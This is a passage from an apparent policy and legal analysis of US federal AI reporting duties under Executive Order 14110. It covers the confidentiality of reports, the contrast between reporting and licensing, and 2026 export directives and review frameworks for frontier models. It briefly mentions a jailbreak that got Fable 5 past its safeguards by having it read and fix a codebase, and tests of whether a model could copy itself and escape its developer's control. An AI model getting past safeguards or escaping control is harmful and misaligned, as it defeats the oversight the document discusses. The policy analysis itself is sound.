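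The associations also asked for stronger protection of the reports, and SIIA and CCIA wanted BIS to consult companies before changing the questions. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), which wanted BIS to withdraw the rule, objected that reporting would be "ongoing and indefinite". That description is accurate for a company that trains large models continually, but Cedar's duty would have ended after seven quarters with no reportable activity.

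### Requests for faster and fuller reports

Civil society groups and researchers mostly thought BIS was asking for too little. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, Chaudhry (2024) proposed in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* that companies report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovering them. The think tank IAPS similarly asked BIS to provide for reports between the quarterly dates in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*.

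The quarterly schedule could have delayed news of a dangerous capability by two months or more, as it could have for a theft of model weights. The groups' proposal was compatible with much of what the trade associations wanted, because BIS could have required full reports less often while also requiring a brief, immediate notice of anything serious.

Chaudhry also wanted companies to send the raw data from red-team tests, including results they had set aside as anomalous, because averages can hide rare but dangerous answers. If a model gave useless answers to 98 out of 100 requests for help with a weapon and complete instructions in the other two, its average score would look reassuring, even though a patient attacker would need only about 50 attempts to succeed. But the raw data would contain the instructions, so anyone who stole the report would have them too. Chaudhry's fallback, reporting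 the range and distribution of the results, would have revealed most of the problem at much less risk.

He also asked for anonymous profiles of the testers, covering their expertise and any financial ties to the developer, since a tester who profits from the model's sales has a reason to find it safe.

Several commenters wanted BIS to hear from a company's employees as well as its management. Chaudhry recommended a confidential channel for staff, and IAPS recommended a voluntary one that third parties could also use. Palisade Research's *Response to DOC Proposed AI Reporting* proposed interviews in which officials would ask employees about their safety concerns and the models' capabilities. These suggestions were useful because an employee could have told officials if a report left out a worrying test. Section 705 already allowed sworn testimony, so interviews would not have needed a new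 law.

Palisade Research also asked BIS to collect companies' forecasts of when they or their rivals would develop particular capabilities, and to require a summary that non-experts could understand. Chaudhry proposed a national registry of large collections of AI chips, with reports from chipmakers and cloud companies. The registry would have let officials check a developer's account of its training against independent records of the hardware. It was the most ambitious proposal because it would have extended reporting to companies that neither trained large models nor owned large clusters.

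### What remained after 20 January 2025

BIS had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order, 101 days after comments closed. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new administration's AI policy.

The proposed rule never had legal force because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not issue a final version. It would have added Executive Order 14110 to the legal authorities cited in BIS's survey regulations. The copy of those regulations that BIS shows to survey recipients cites only the Defense Production Act and the 2012 executive order that delegated the act's information-gathering power. BIS could in principle have finished a similar rule under those two authorities, but the new administration had just revoked the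 policy the rule was meant to carry out.

The 2024 survey had a more durable legal basis, since the revocation left BIS's general survey power in place. A company that had ignored the survey could not have used the revocation alone as an excuse, though officials' statements from October 2024 suggest that few companies, if any, had ignored it. The 2025 filing lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among BIS's recent surveys, next to studies of influenza vaccines and older types of computer chip. This is almost certainly the 2024 survey, and its place in the list indicates that BIS treated it as another industry study.

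A 2025 Department of Commerce notice confirms that answering such surveys is still compulsory. Since the revocation, however, developers have not had to tell BIS about training runs unless asked.

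## Confidentiality of the reports and how the government could use them

A full answer to the 2024 survey could have revealed a developer's training plans to a rival, or the security measures protecting its model weights to a thief. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act forbids disclosure of such answers but puts few limits on how officials may use them within the government.

### What the law keeps secret

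Under the U.S. Code, information that the government obtains through section 705 is confidential if the President deems it so or the company supplying it asks for confidential treatment. Nobody may publish or disclose confidential information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defence.

BIS applies the statute's confidentiality rule through 15 CFR 702.3, which took effect in August 2015. BIS deems every answer to its surveys confidential, so a company does not have to mark pages or justify a request for confidentiality, though it may still make one. In the Federal Register (2015), BIS acknowledged that such requests were probably redundant but kept the option because the statute provides for it. The President's power to lift confidentiality has been delegated to the Secretary of Commerce and then to the Under Secretary for Industry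 and Security, who heads BIS.

"Confidential" in this sense is separate from the security classification of the same name. An official does not need a security clearance just because BIS has deemed an answer confidential.

Anyone who wilfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A company that wilfully refuses to answer a survey faces the same maximum penalty. An official would commit the offence by selling a developer's plans, but probably not by accidentally emailing them to the wrong address. Because the penalty applies to "any person", it should also cover staff at other agencies who receive a copy. A second law, the Trade Secrets Act, punishes federal employees who disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority.

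BIS promised in the Federal Register to treat everything that companies sent under its proposed rule of September 2024 as confidential under section 702.3 of its regulations. That section covers only answers to a "survey", which BIS defines as a questionnaire or other request for information. A quarterly notice does not clearly meet this definition, because the company sends it before BIS has asked any questions. A company could have avoided this uncertainty by requesting confidential treatment, since section 705(d) would then have protected the notice directly.

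The rule does not stop a company from publishing its own information. Alder, the imaginary developer that tested its model for six months, could have published its red-team results in a system card the day it sent them to BIS. Read literally, though, the regulation would not let BIS publish the same results even with Alder's permission, because BIS has deemed them confidential and the only exception is the Under Secretary's finding about national defence.

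A report can also contain confidential information from third parties. Under BIS's regulations, a private non-disclosure agreement does not excuse a company from answering, so a developer might have to hand over test methods that an outside evaluator had shared in confidence.

### Freedom-of-information requests

Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act covers records that another statute keeps secret. According to the Department of Justice, that statute qualifies only if it leaves officials no discretion about withholding the records, sets particular criteria for withholding, or names particular types of matter to be withheld.

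BIS has described its position in different ways. In an earlier survey of the space industry, it told companies that their answers were exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests. In its *Supporting Statement* for a 2022 survey of microelectronics companies, it promised only to rely on "the appropriate exemptions". The second promise is safer because section 705(d) may not qualify under Exemption 3.

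The closest precedent began in 1975, when the American Jewish Congress asked the Commerce Department for reports that exporters had to file if a foreign country asked them to support a boycott of a friendly nation. The department refused, citing an export law's secrecy rule, which had almost the same wording as section 705(d). In *American Jewish Congress et al., Appellants, v. Juanita M. Kreps*, Robinson (1978) held for the federal appeals court in Washington that the rule did not meet Exemption 3. The rule gave officials discretion, because the head of the agency could lift the secrecy. It applied to anything the department collected under a broad statute, rather than to a particular type of matter. It also told the agency head to consider only "the national interest", which was too vague to count as a criterion.

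The first two objections also apply to section 705(d). The government could reply to the third that "national defense" is narrower than "national interest". The court did approve of a nuclear secrecy law that depended on "undue risk to the common defense and security". But that law gave officials a standard for deciding when publication would be dangerous, while section 705(d) gives them a standard only for deciding when secrecy would be dangerous.

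The Commerce Department still uses section 705(d), and cited it four times in fiscal year 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3*. That chart marks each statute that a court has accepted with an asterisk, and 705(d) has none. A separate Department of Justice list of court rulings includes the Defense Production Act's secrecy rule for reviews of foreign investment, but not its rule for surveys. The same list includes several rulings that accept the secrecy of export licence applications, so Congress can write a rule that qualifies if it names the type of record.

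Even a requester who won on Exemption 3 would probably not have received most of a developer's report, because Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers commercial information that its owner keeps private, at least when the government has promised to keep it private too. That description fits training plans and security measures well, but not the location of a computing cluster that is visible from the road.

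In the 1978 case, the export law had lapsed for almost nine months. Robinson called it a "thorny question" whether reports already in the government's files had lost their protection, but the court did not need to answer it. The same question could soon arise for the AI survey, because the Defense Production Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026 and section 705(d), which protects the answers, lacks the two-year extension in 705(a). If Congress lets the act lapse, a requester could argue that 705(d) no longer protects the 2024 answers, although Exemption 4 would still apply.

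### Who inside the government could read a report

Section 705(d) does not specify whether giving a report to another agency counts as disclosing it, but the section's history suggests that it does not. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph that barred disclosure of information held by the Office of Price Stabilization, a Korean War price-control agency, to the public "or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress removed the paragraph in 1992. Because Congress had expressly restricted sharing between agencies only for those records, the remaining text probably allows it.

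BIS's practice also suggests that other agencies could see the reports. It runs surveys at the request of agencies such as the Defense Department and NASA, and chooses the recipients with them. In the microelectronics survey, BIS promised not to share individual answers with any "non-government entity", which implies that government bodies could see them. The 2024 AI survey may have contained a different promise. Executive Order 14110 also called for companies to provide the information to "the Federal Government", not to BIS alone.

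| Possible reader | What the texts settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | It collects the reports and must keep them secret | How many of its staff may read them |
| AI Safety Institute | It belongs to the same department as BIS | Whether BIS had to show it companies' test results |
| Defence, energy and intelligence agencies | The Commerce Department had to consult their leaders about the technical conditions | Whether they could read individual reports |
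| Congress | The Freedom of Information Act is no reason to refuse a request from Congress | Whether section 705(d) is |
| State governments | Section 705 gives them no right to see a report | Whether BIS could share one without lifting the secrecy |
| Researchers and the public | BIS may not give them individual answers unless the Under Secretary lifts the secrecy | Whether a court would order the release of any part |

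The AI Safety Institute had a use for companies' test results. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Biden signed that October, made the institute the main contact for voluntary testing. It also gave agencies that conducted or funded tests of AI systems 30 days to send the institute the results. That deadline would not have applied to a developer's report to BIS, because the developer had run and paid for the tests. The institute also had to send the President a yearly summary of assessments that it had conducted or that others had shared with it. If BIS had passed companies' results on to the institute, they could have reached the President in that summary.

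The memorandum assigned classified testing for cyber threats to the National Security Agency and for nuclear and radiological risks to the Energy Department. Both could have used developers' reports to decide what to test first. For example, if a company reported that its model had written working exploits for one kind of software, the agency testing for cyber threats could have started with that kind.

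A test result's protection could have depended on how it reached the government. Section 705(d) did not apply to a result that a company gave the institute under a voluntary agreement, because nobody had used section 705 to obtain it. If the company sent the same result to BIS in answer to the survey, anyone who wilfully leaked BIS's copy could go to prison under the act.

It is less clear whether Congress could obtain the reports. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington let the Federal Trade Commission give a House subcommittee a company's figures on its gas reserves, although the law barred the commission from making trade secrets public. A committee that wanted the AI reports could cite that case. BIS could answer that section 705(d) also forbids disclosing information, which is broader than a ban on making it public. BIS would probably have offered a summary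 first. The microelectronics survey, for instance, was meant to support a report to Congress that might be classified.

### What officials could do with a report

In its September 2024 notice, BIS said it planned to use the reports to decide whether to support the development of models, judge which were fit for defence products, and prepare for hostile use. Section 705 is a power to obtain information, so BIS could not have used it to forbid a release, even if a company reported that its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Under the October 2024 memorandum, the AI Safety Institute would have told the developer about such a finding and recommended ways to reduce the risk, which the developer could have declined to follow.

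Section 705(d) restricts disclosure but not use, so a report could still have led to action under some other law. The census law, by contrast, bars the use of census answers for anything except statistics, according to the 1978 ruling. BIS says it has told recipients of some surveys that their individual answers would not affect their eligibility for government funding. The proposed AI rule included no such promise, and one would have made little sense, since BIS wanted the reports partly to judge which models the defence industry could use.

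The reports were most likely to lead to enforcement through export controls, because BIS also administers those. If a developer reported that a foreign company held a copy of a model's weights, that could have prompted an investigation. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models, using the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. The Trump administration abandoned it in May, before companies had to comply.

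A company could not easily have stopped the government from using its answers against it, because companies have no right against self-incrimination. Until 1970, section 705 contained a rule on immunity for individuals who had to testify after claiming that right. Congress then moved that subject into a general immunity law.

However, secrecy would have made a public court case harder. Filing a report in open court would have disclosed it, so government lawyers would have had to ask the judge to seal it, get the same evidence another way, or persuade the Under Secretary to lift the secrecy.

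The Under Secretary could also have lifted confidentiality to warn people. Suppose a developer reported that it would publish a model's weights the following week and that the model could break into a widely used hospital system. The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the Under Secretary could reasonably have found that withholding the report would harm the national defence, and told hospitals to prepare. Section 702.3 did not require the Under Secretary to consult the developer first or give reasons. A report that a model gave racially biased advice on mortgages would have been much harder to release, because its connection with defence is weak.

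### Candour against outside scrutiny

The main argument for confidentiality is that companies write more frankly when rivals and attackers cannot read their reports. A developer has good reason not to publish an unrepaired flaw in its defences. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six security controls. Confidentiality still matters when the law requires companies to answer, because they can give short, guarded replies to loosely worded questions.

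Because the reports were confidential, nobody outside the government could check the tests. A university biologist might have noticed that a developer had asked its model the wrong questions about viruses, while the officials reading the report might not have. State governments also could not have used the findings when writing their own laws. California has since required developers to publish some of their safety information.

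BIS normally deals with this problem by publishing only totals. That works for a survey of about 1,000 microelectronics companies but poorly for one of at most 15 AI developers. Suppose BIS announced that four clusters had a combined speed of 8 × 10^20 operations per second. If analysts had already estimated three of them at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 × 10^20, anyone could work out the fourth:

8 − (1.5 + 2 + 2.5) = 2, or 2 × 10^20 operations per second

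The boycott reports are a better precedent. The Commerce Department at first released only statistics on them. In October 1976 President Gerald Ford directed the department to make future reports public, and in 1977 Congress put the same policy into law. The department could still withhold certain business details if publishing them would put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

A similar rule for AI could have made public which companies had reported and which dangers they had tested for, while keeping their security measures secret. The public would then have learned that Birch, the imaginary company that checked only whether its chatbot was accurate and polite, had no results on biological weapons. BIS would have needed a new law or a finding by the Under Secretary to make this change, because any company can invoke section 705(d) by asking for confidential treatment.

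### Collection and storage

Confidentiality also depends on how well the government protects its copies. BIS acknowledged in its 2024 notice that the information was "extremely sensitive" and invited comments on how to collect and store it, but the proposed rule would have required companies to email their quarterly notices to BIS. Trade associations asked for stronger protection in their comments.

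BIS was to tell each company how to submit its detailed answers, so those might not have gone by email. But even from a notice, a competitor could have learned that a particular developer planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations within six months. A later email confirming that the developer had no such plans would have interested its investors just as much. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and accessed the account of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department would collect the reports.

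For the microelectronics survey, BIS budgeted for three full-time employees, asked companies to fill in spreadsheets and planned to combine the answers in one database. If BIS had handled AI reports the same way, a spy could have found descriptions of every leading developer's defences in one place. The spy would still have had to get past those defences to steal any weights, but would have known which developer to try first.

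Section 705 already allowed officials to inspect records at a company's premises, so BIS could have collected short summaries and read the most sensitive material there. This would have been safer because BIS would have held much less material that could be stolen, but it would have taken more of officials' time.

### The answers to the 2024 survey

In October 2024, officials announced that companies had reported, without revealing any findings. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, the first responses came from major AI developers and providers of computing power.

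In the proposed rule, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, a strangely wide range for an agency that had surveyed the developers more than seven months earlier. For the number of models above the computation threshold, it cited Epoch AI's public data rather than the survey. BIS may have been avoiding any figure that would reveal what companies had told it, or the survey answers may have left it unsure.

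The reports remained confidential after Trump revoked the order in January 2025, because the Defense Production Act and the 2015 regulation protect them. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still contained section 702.3 in July 2026. Officials who leaked a 2024 answer could therefore face prosecution while the act remains in force.

BIS probably still has the answers, because federal agencies generally may not destroy records without the approval of the National Archives. The current administration may use them for purposes that Biden's officials never mentioned, since section 705(d) does not limit their use to the original inquiry. They are less useful now, because training plans from early 2024 concern models that developers have since finished or abandoned. The descriptions of security may have become outdated more slowly, because a company can replace its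 leading model several times without moving to a new data centre or changing who has access to the weights.

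## How a duty to report differs from a licence

Officials who read a developer's report under the 2023 order could ask questions and prepare for the model's release, but the order gave them no power to delay or block it. A government that wants to know about a risky product early has four main options. It can accept whatever information companies volunteer, require them to report, require notice followed by a waiting period, or forbid the activity until an authority approves it.

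| Arrangement | What the company must do | What the government may do next | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Nothing, beyond keeping any promise it has made | Ask questions and give advice | The company can go ahead |
| Compulsory reporting | Send the information on time | Ask follow-up questions, punish a failure to report, or act under some other law | The company can go ahead |
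| Advance notice with a waiting period | Send the information, then wait for a fixed time | Prolong the wait or try to stop the activity | The company can go ahead when the time runs out |
| Licensing | Apply, then wait for approval | Approve, refuse, attach conditions, or withdraw approval later | The company may not go ahead |

The United States uses both of the stricter arrangements in other fields. Companies planning a large merger must notify two federal agencies and then usually wait 30 days. The agencies can extend the wait by requesting more documents, but they generally need a court order to stop the merger. If they do nothing, the companies can merge when the wait ends. A drug company, by contrast, may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, however long that takes.

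The difference is clearest when officials are slow. Suppose Cedar, the imaginary developer with one large training run, has a model ready on 1 March and nobody in the government looks at it for two months. Under voluntary disclosure or compulsory reporting, Cedar can release the model on 1 March. Under a 30-day waiting period, it can release the model on 31 March if it gives notice on 1 March. Under licensing, it is still waiting for approval in May. A staff shortage therefore weakens a reporting scheme but makes a licensing scheme stricter.

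### Where the 2023 order stood

Section 4.2 required companies to report their training plans, the ownership and protection of their model weights, and their red-team results. They had to report the plans before a model existed, but they didn't have to wait for a reply. Under BIS's proposed rule, Cedar could have emailed its notice on 15 April and begun training on 16 April, without waiting for BIS to send its questions.

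A company could have released a dangerous model without violating section 4.2 if it had first reported the model accurately, but concealing a reportable training run would have broken the law.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

Licensing was under discussion when Biden's officials were writing the order. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, and Senator John Kennedy asked him what rules he would write. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control.

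The order's interim rule also covered tests of self-replication, but it only required developers to report them. Under Altman's plan, a developer could have lost its licence if its model copied itself to an outside computer.

In September 2023, seven weeks before the order, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on that subcommittee, published an outline for a law. Companies would have needed a licence from an independent oversight body to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have had to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body would have had the power to audit applicants.

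This would have covered more models than the order did. GPT-4 was already on the market, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used about a fifth of the computation set as the order's threshold, so OpenAI could have needed a licence for a model that it did not have to report under the interim conditions.

Congress did not pass a licensing law, and Biden could not easily have created a general licensing scheme without one, because section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain only information.

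### The 2025 export rule on model weights

BIS did have licensing power over exports, and it used that power on AI models in January 2025, a few days before Biden left office. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion mainly controlled advanced chips, but it also required a licence to send a model's weights abroad if training had taken more than 10^26 operations and the developer had not published the weights. It exempted most transfers to companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries.

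An American developer that wanted to put a copy of such a model in a data centre run by a company from outside that group would have had to apply to BIS for a licence and wait for a reply before sending the files. The same developer could have trained the model in the United States, released it to American customers and sold foreigners access over the internet without a licence, because none of this would have moved the weights abroad.

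Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

### The argument that reporting leads to licensing

The diffusion rule gives some support to people who think that a reporting duty is the first stage of a licensing scheme. The agency that had collected reports on models above 10^26 operations was asking for licences at the same threshold less than a year after its first survey. The argument runs as follows:

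1. Reports tell officials which company is about to release which model.
2. An official who has received a warning will take the blame if the model later causes harm, so the official has a reason to ask the company to wait.
3. The company wants government contracts, export permissions and goodwill, so it agrees.
4. After a few such requests, companies wait for a sign of approval before every release, although no law requires them to.

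The usual reply is that officials cannot block a release with information alone. If a company refuses a request to wait, they need a law that lets them insist. BIS did not need the reports to write the diffusion rule, because export law already gave it the power to require licences. The survey's history also supports the reply. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government made its first request for an American company to restrict a model before release in June 2026, more than two years after BIS sent the survey and 17 months after the reporting duty ended.

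A duty to report can become something close to a licence, as it did for new chemicals in the United States. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let a company start making a new chemical 90 days after it notified the Environmental Protection Agency, unless the agency intervened. Forty years later, Congress changed the law so that the company must wait until the agency has made a finding about the chemical's risks.

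Government purchasing can produce a similar result faster. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) gives the example of FedRAMP, a federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. It began as guidance to agencies, soon became a practical requirement for selling them cloud services, and later became law. FedRAMP was never a licence to operate, because a company could still sell to private customers without it, but few large suppliers want to lose the government's business.

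These cases support the argument as a claim about officials' power, but weaken it as a claim about reports. A report's effect depends on whether the officials who learn of a dangerous model can use another law or the budget to put pressure on its developer. BIS always could, because it ran export controls as well as the survey.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying and protects secret government networks, decides which models qualify.

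Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask whether a model it is developing qualifies;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it;
- work with the government to choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
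|---|---|---|
| Company's part | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| What the government receives | Information about the model | Access to the model |
| Which models | Chiefly those above 10^26 operations | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability |
| When | From the planning of the training run | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

On paper, the 2026 order is therefore less demanding than the 2023 order. But if a developer agrees, officials can test the model themselves, which is better than receiving a report. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

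The signed text reflects a dispute over licensing. Tillipman reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days of government access, and that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before its scheduled start. The cancellation reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, some of whom feared that voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. Trump signed the version with the 30-day window twelve days later.

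Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It does not take away powers that agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 expressly leaves those powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The June directive to Anthropic

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

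The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. This is the company's account of a dispute in which it had a large commercial interest, and the government did not publish its evidence.

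According to Just Security, the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department can use that law to "inform" a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has regularly sent such letters to American chip firms about particular customers in China, but a letter covering every foreigner had no precedent.

The directive also went much further than the abandoned 2025 rule, which would have controlled the movement of weight files, because it covered anyone who used the models. It could reach a French engineer in San Francisco because US export law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's own country.

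Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, which confirms that one had been. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. DW reports that a letter from Lutnick, seen by Reuters, tied the decision to commitments by Anthropic, including a promise to proactively look for security problems and address them.

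For those 18 days, the government had a real licensing requirement for two AI models. It was unusual because it came after the models' release, formally applied only to foreigners, and had no published criteria for Anthropic to meet. But a company that ignored it would have committed an export offence, and the models would have stayed off the market unless the government acted again.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

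OpenAI's case involved no legal order. In late June two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI released it to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved these companies, while OpenAI wrote that it had told the government they were participating.

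OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month. The company accepted the limit as a short-term step towards a wider release, but said such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The model went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how to release their models.

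As far as anyone can tell from public documents, the official was right about the law. OpenAI would not have broken Executive Order 14409 by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But Anthropic's two models were still unavailable to the public that day because of a letter the company had received two weeks earlier, and OpenAI had good reason to expect one too. The request worked because the government had shown that it could use export controls instead.

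In practice, OpenAI's position resembled a duty to give notice and wait more than a licence requirement. Axios reports that officials supported the plan for a broad release within weeks unless the extra testing raised concerns, so OpenAI might not have needed explicit approval for that release. The selection of the first 20 customers was closer to licensing, if Axios is right that the government had to approve each one.

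Such approvals may have continued. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need the government's agreement on which organisations got early access to their most advanced cyber models. The companies had previously chosen these organisations themselves. The new process was to run through Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official replied that participation was voluntary and that the government did not approve releases, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

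### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework was supposed to replace these improvised arrangements. A White House official told Axios that it was complete by the 1 August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House showed the framework to a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but it had no plans to publish it (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

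Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended those meetings. They told Axios, for a second *Scoop* (2026) published in August, that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". This definition excludes open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release.

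Leaving out open models makes sense for a scheme based on early access, since Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba have no reason to seek Washington's approval. But early access would be most valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

Secrecy is harder to defend because developers need to know the rules to follow them, although keeping the test questions classified does stop developers from training their models to pass. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right called for publication and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Unlike its largest competitors, a small company that has never seen the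 framework can't tell whether its next model is covered.

The non-profit Protect Democracy filed a records request and a lawsuit, and in September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". On 13 October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published it, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could share those models with foreign governments.

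The administration meanwhile added another voluntary arrangement at the end of September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, promising internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

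### Whether the result is licensing

Critics from different political camps describe the outcome as de facto licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. On this view, the government now sets the standards for advanced models, chooses who gets them early and decides when the public may have them, without explicit authority from Congress. Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis and *The Many Open Questions*, describes the regulations in Biden's order as small by comparison.

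*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, calls the June order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a licence. Sacks objected to the restrictions on competitive grounds after Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one benchmark in July. He warned that other countries would not follow American rules.

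Tillipman expects the pressure to come more from government purchasing than from export letters. An agency that buys AI can give a better score to suppliers whose models have been through the government's review, and later make the review a condition of bidding, even if no regulation mentions a license. The condition can also reach developers that have no contract with the agency, because a consulting firm that builds a federal service on another company's model may require that model's developer to take part too.

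The administration answers that companies remain free to decline. Several developers welcomed the June order. Altman thought it got the balance right, and Anthropic called it an important step. Their support is weaker evidence than it seems, because both companies sell to the government and, as Tillipman observes, agreeing to a voluntary scheme is the best argument against a compulsory one. The danger is a better defence, since a temporary restriction was reasonable if officials honestly believed that people could use Fable 5 to attack hospitals or power companies. Conner accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate.

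The label fits some of these events much better than others. The June letter imposed a licence requirement in the ordinary legal sense. The limits on GPT-5.6 had a similar effect for about two weeks, but they came from a request that would have been risky to refuse. The framework's status is uncertain while its text is secret. Companies reportedly join to stay in the government's "good graces", which suggests pressure rather than a prohibition. A company with no federal contracts and no fear of an export letter could probably ignore the framework.

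None of this resulted from Biden's reporting duty, which had ended long before. The government appears to have acted against Anthropic because someone shared a jailbreak with officials after Fable 5 was public, and no quarterly report would have contained that jailbreak. OpenAI's experience fits the argument about reporting better, since officials learned of GPT-5.6 from the company's previews and then asked for a delay. But those previews were voluntary, so anyone who opposes compulsory reports for this reason should also worry about voluntary ones.

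Anthropic might have fared better under a formal licence than it did under the June letter, because a licensing law can require published standards, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. In its statement on the directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and complained that the letter met none of those conditions. Conner likewise wants Congress to let the President restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Some bills now in Congress would let officials stop a model.

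## What state laws took from the federal reporting model

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most advanced AI models since Biden signed the order. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their common subjects as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California and New York use the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. However, California's law does not require companies to disclose what they plan to train, which was the first thing the order required them to report.

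### SB 1047, California's vetoed bill

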